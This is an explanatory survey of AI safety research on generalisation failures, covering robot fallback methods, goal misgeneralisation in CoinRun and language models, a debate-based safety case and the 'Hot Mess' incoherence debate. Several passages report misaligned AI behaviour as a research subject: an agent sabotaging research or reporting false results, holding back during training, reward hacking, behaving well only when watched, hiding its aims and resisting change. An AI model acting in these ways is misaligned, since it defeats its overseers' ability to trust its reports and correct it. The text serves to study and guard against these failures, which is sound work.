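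In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) train a network to score each action proposed for a robot arm. The score estimates how bad the worst moment still to come will be, judged by whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar and whether the gripper can grasp it. If the score is negative, the system adjusts the action in small steps toward a higher score instead of switching to a separate fallback. Ahmed and Begum trained the network on about 500 rollouts per task in a digital replica of the workspace, where failures are harmless.

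On two real tasks with a piece of candy, success reportedly rose from 25% and 20% to 100%, with 50 rollouts per condition. (The 25% can't be exact, since a quarter of 50 is not a whole number.) With 50 successes in 50 rollouts, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 94% under those conditions. The objects had moved by at most 5 cm and turned by at most 30 degrees, and the scores became unreliable beyond that range. The scoring network also relies on the policy's own processing of the camera image, so a shift that makes the policy fail can make its safeguard fail too.

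| Method | What takes over | What it assumes about the fallback | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | An escape plan, then a simple controller | It stays safe inside a known region using only reliable sensors | Stays within safety limits with a stated probability |
| Malaniya and colleagues | A complete but slower controller | It reaches the goal from every state | Reaches the goal eventually |
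| Huang and colleagues | A more cautious policy | It lowers the error rate if used for long enough | A limit on the average rate of prediction errors |
| Ahmed and Begum | A correction to the policy's own action | The learned score is accurate | Nothing formal |

### Making the default answer a cautious one

Networks may also have a built-in fallback. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means assigning each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight image and text datasets and three training objectives.

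Kang and colleagues trace it to how signals pass through a network. Unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the network's weights less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on fixed numbers that the network adds regardless of the input, which training has set close to the best constant answer.

They propose choosing the training objective so that this constant is the cautious choice. Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten equally common classes and scores 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without looking at the picture, naming any class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. In the tests, models trained to predict these scores abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training.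 Both kinds of model did about equally well on familiar pictures.

The constant answer may be dangerous for a policy that copies an expert. If the delivery robot learned to match a person's speed and steering as closely as possible on average, its best constant answer is the person's average movement, which is to drive straight ahead at normal walking pace. To make stopping the default, its makers would have to train it to predict the reward of each action, with harsh enough penalties for accidents.

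The drift is also only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images altered by an adversary, and could not say in general when to rely on it. They left decisions over many steps to future work. The drift also cannot help when the situation has changed but the network's inputs still resemble its training data. The robot arm that reached for the wrong spot after its camera moved was acting on image positions familiar from training.

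### When many robots stop at once

A fallback that is safe for one robot can fail for a fleet. Suppose 500 delivery robots share 15 remote operators, and each robot stops to ask for help in 1% of ten-minute periods. If the robots stop independently, an average of five ask for help per period, and the chance that more than 15 do is below 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the robots stop only for a shared reason, such as sudden snow, which affects all of them in one period out of 100. Each robot still stops 1% of the time, so any guarantee about how often a single robot stops still holds. But in that one period, 500 robots call 15 operators. At two minutes per call, the last robot waits more than an hour, possibly in the middle of a crossing. Stopped robots also block the pavement, which creates an unfamiliar situation for any still moving.

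In December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut, which can put out the traffic lights across a whole district at once. To plan for such events, an operator needs a limit on how many vehicles will stop together, and data on individual vehicles can't provide one. Similarly, the mentor theorem limits the total number of questions but not how many arrive at once, and it assumes that the mentor answers every one immediately. A fleet is less vulnerable to such events if its vehicles can first move out of the way without help, as Sinha and colleagues' drone does when it heads for a field.

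### Renewing a guarantee by retraining

When conditions change, developers can also keep training the policy while it is in use, so that its guarantee refers to recent data. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. In training, two AI systems debate an answer and a human judges the debate, with the aim that honesty earns the highest reward. If this works, the agent makes errors in at most a small share of cases. Training continues during use to keep that share from rising as the questions change.

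This is enough only when the stakes of each decision are low. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost and k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that behaves as intended, is at most proportional to

ρ × k × √T

Suppose a late parcel counts as a loss of 5 and the delivery robot's makers retrain it after every 100 deliveries. If the unknown constant is 1, the average loss per delivery over T deliveries is at most 5 × 100/√T. This bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 deliveries, since the loss on a delivery can never exceed 5 anyway, and falls to 0.5 after a million. Halving the bound takes four times as many deliveries, which is far better than the mentor theorem's factor of four million. But the comparison is uneven, because this bound assumes that a few errors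 cannot do serious damage.

If one bad decision can cause a collision that costs 100,000, the same formula needs 400 trillion deliveries to bring the average down to 0.5. Retraining also starts only after somebody notices an error, so it can't prevent the first collision or any others in the 100 deliveries before the new version is ready. An error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and the guarantee does not limit which decisions those are.

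Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by restricting what the agent can do. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. Such an argument would need, among other things, evidence that the agent isn't deliberately holding back during training, and human judgements that reliably reward correct answers. The reset also makes most errors recoverable, which is the assumption Plaut and colleagues set out to remove. Some environments can't be reset, such as a public road after a delivery robot has a collision.

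## Can a policy stay capable while pursuing the wrong goal?

Most of the failures so far are failures of skill, as when a gripper closes on air or a robot slides off the kerb. A policy can also keep its skill in new conditions but use it to bring about the wrong outcome, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose customers always left their porch lights on when they expected a parcel during the delivery robot's training. The robot may have learned to look for the right house number or for a lit porch, and its training record would be the same either way. If a customer later forgets the light and a neighbour leaves one on, a robot that learned to look for a lit porch will drive as well as before but leave the parcel next door.

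A policy's "goal" here is the outcome its behaviour reliably brings about, whether or not the network contains a stated aim.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of capable policies pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

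The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they did not ignore it completely.

The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's prediction peaked just before it. The policy had apparently learned to go right and the critic had apparently learned to value the wall, although the reward was for neither.

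The reward was correct. With a bad reward, a policy can score well while doing something its designers dislike. Here the policy scored badly on the same reward it was trained on, because the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so training rewarded heading for the end as much as heading for the coin.

Varying a few training levels can be enough to separate the two. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner where the reward had usually been until its possible locations in training covered quite a large area.

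It is also hard to predict which goal a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects were still orderly. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often, and the prediction was correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted after a second round with a different goal.

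### Wrong goals in language models

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to fail in this way. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time.

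Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions labelled A only. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because it now almost always answered as Alice. In one variation, the characters gave the letter after the right answer instead of refusing. Training on either label again ruined performance on the other, even though consistently giving the next letter requires working out the right answer first.

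The researchers designed this failure, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often they happen. Their mathematical model suggests how one could arise by accident. It treats a trained system as a mixture of fixed policies, and training shifts weight towards those with above-average reward. If two policies tie for the highest training reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" tie when the coin is always at the end, so the reward cannot correct the network's initial preference between them.

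Barzdukas and colleagues also labelled tasks by year. A model trained on 2025 tasks performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who retrained such a model every year would see good results on recent data, then a new failure when the year changed.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a simpler case. A model trained on questions whose right answer was always option A learned to favour that position. This rule is wrong, but choosing A takes no skill, so the result is weaker evidence that a policy can stay capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

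### When more skill means a larger loss

Suppose the delivery robot heads for the lit porch. It earns 10 for delivering to the right house, loses 20 for delivering to the wrong one, and earns nothing if it gets stuck on the way. If it reaches the porch on a share s of trips, and the porch is the wrong one on a share w of those trips, its average reward is s × (10 − 30w).

| Share of trips with the wrong porch lit | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
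|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward if it reaches the porch on 50% of trips | 5 | 2 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Average reward if it reaches the porch on 90% of trips | 9 | 3.6 | −4.5 | −18 |

Once the wrong porch is lit on more than a third of trips, the better driver earns less reward than the worse one, even though a test in the original conditions would have favoured the better driver. The share of trips that end at a lit porch stays the same across each row, so a degradation curve of this share would be flat while the average reward fell sharply.

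*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes a loss of capability from pursuit of the wrong goal by scoring policies on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute. Policies scored high on the substitute when they scored low on the intended goal, which suggests that they failed because they were competently pursuing the substitute. This check works only if someone has already guessed the substitute.

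### Which guarantees still apply

A guarantee about the intended reward holds whatever goal the policy has learned, because its proof uses only the scores. If the makers certify the robot on randomly drawn streets where some neighbours leave their lights on, the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality applies to other streets drawn from the same source. The total variation bound also holds, but moving every coin brings the distance close to 1, so the bound is vacuous. Worst-case training protects against the wrong goal only if the uncertainty set includes environments where the two goals conflict.

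Guarantees about other quantities can hold without being useful. A limit on collisions does not constrain who receives the parcel. A monitor that relied on the CoinRun critic would report high predicted reward as the agent finished a level without the coin. Even a detector that compares actual costs with a certified bound will miss the problem if the operator records every parcel left on a porch as delivered.

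Rejectron's approach should work better in principle, because the rules "house number" and "lit porch" both fit the training data but disagree on the new streets. The robot would stop where they disagree, if both rules are among the candidates and the makers have examples from those streets.

### The case for caution

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures are failures to generalise. Developers presumably would not deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if a deployed system behaves badly, a difference between training and deployment is a likely cause. Plaut counts attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help as one such difference. Another is the change from supervised to unsupervised work, where a system that had behaved well only while people were watching could behave badly.

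Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table and then finds a vase there. Its training data don't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. More varied training could cover vases but not everything else, and constant supervision is impractical for large numbers of systems. He therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

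Plaut acknowledges exceptions to the argument. A fault may have been present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, or the developers may have accepted it. Several agents can cause harm together even when each behaves safely alone. A system deliberately hiding its aims would have reason not to ask for help. Plaut responds that training should include asking for help, so that the agent stays uncertain about its objective and benefits from learning more about it.

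His group's results on CoinRun show how hard it can be to recognize an unfamiliar situation. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Two standard ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs, including one based on disagreement among several models, did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than detectors usually face. Another possible reason is that the models being compared had all learned to run right.

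Two simple rules did best. One triggered a request for help when the policy gave no action a high probability. The other triggered a request with a fixed probability at every step, so a request became more likely the longer a level lasted. The second rule works because running past the coin does no harm in CoinRun, so a late request still helps. It would be much less useful for a robot that had already left a parcel at the wrong house.

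### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Plaut's argument concerns what changes between training and use. But a language model can also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same question on two attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the failures of more capable models will look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They divide error into two parts:

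error = bias² + variance

Suppose the delivery robot should stop at a line. If it always stops one metre too far, its squared error is 1, all from bias. If it stops one metre too far half the time and one metre short the other half, its squared error is still 1, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so the robot scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

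For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same idea to the probabilities of the answers. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would resist being changed.

In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were right about equally often. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but a robot usually can't undo an action and try again.

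These results do not contradict the CoinRun experiment. An agent that runs right in every level makes consistent errors when the coin moves, so its error would be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues' tasks did not separate the trained goal from a substitute, and the researchers believe the tasks' objectives were well specified. The researchers therefore measured what happens as tasks get harder, not as they get less familiar. They also warn that bias could become the main source of error where developers train for the wrong objective.

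### Objections to the measure

Incoherence, measured as the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't show how large the error is. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a highly "incoherent" model may still be capable and dangerous, while a rock is perfectly coherent. If one model's error is 0.50 and 80% of it is variance, its bias term is 0.10. If another's error is 0.05 and 20% of it is variance, its bias term is 0.04. The first model scores as far more incoherent, but its consistent error is also larger.

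Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that having very little bias would be a much better position, and argued that simple measurements predict better than thought experiments. In another reply, the paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only a few answers, while a long one may support many. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, not the models.

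Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem. They scored invented sets of nine answers with Hägele and colleagues' code:

| Nine answers to one question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option, two for another | 0.997 |
| Three right, three for each of two wrong options | 0.94 |
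| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score. This is reasonable for measuring whether the model's errors are consistent, but not for measuring whether the model itself is consistent. Over many questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and is right eight times out of ten on the others, so it scores 10/60, or 0.17. A larger model always gets those five right and is right nine times out of ten on the others. It departs from its usual answer half as often as the small model, but scores 5/5, or 1.

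Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest general-knowledge questions with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. Inconsistency fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families they examined, so the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard tasks is weak. The finding about longer reasoning does not depend on comparing model sizes, but the objection about the questions still applies to it.

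Graham and colleagues also asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. A model that other researchers had misaligned by training it on insecure code averaged about 2.4. Another, trained on details of Hitler's life, was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when asked who it was and when asked who the user was. Models as inconsistent as these last two are poor evidence of how a language model with a stable wrong goal would behave.
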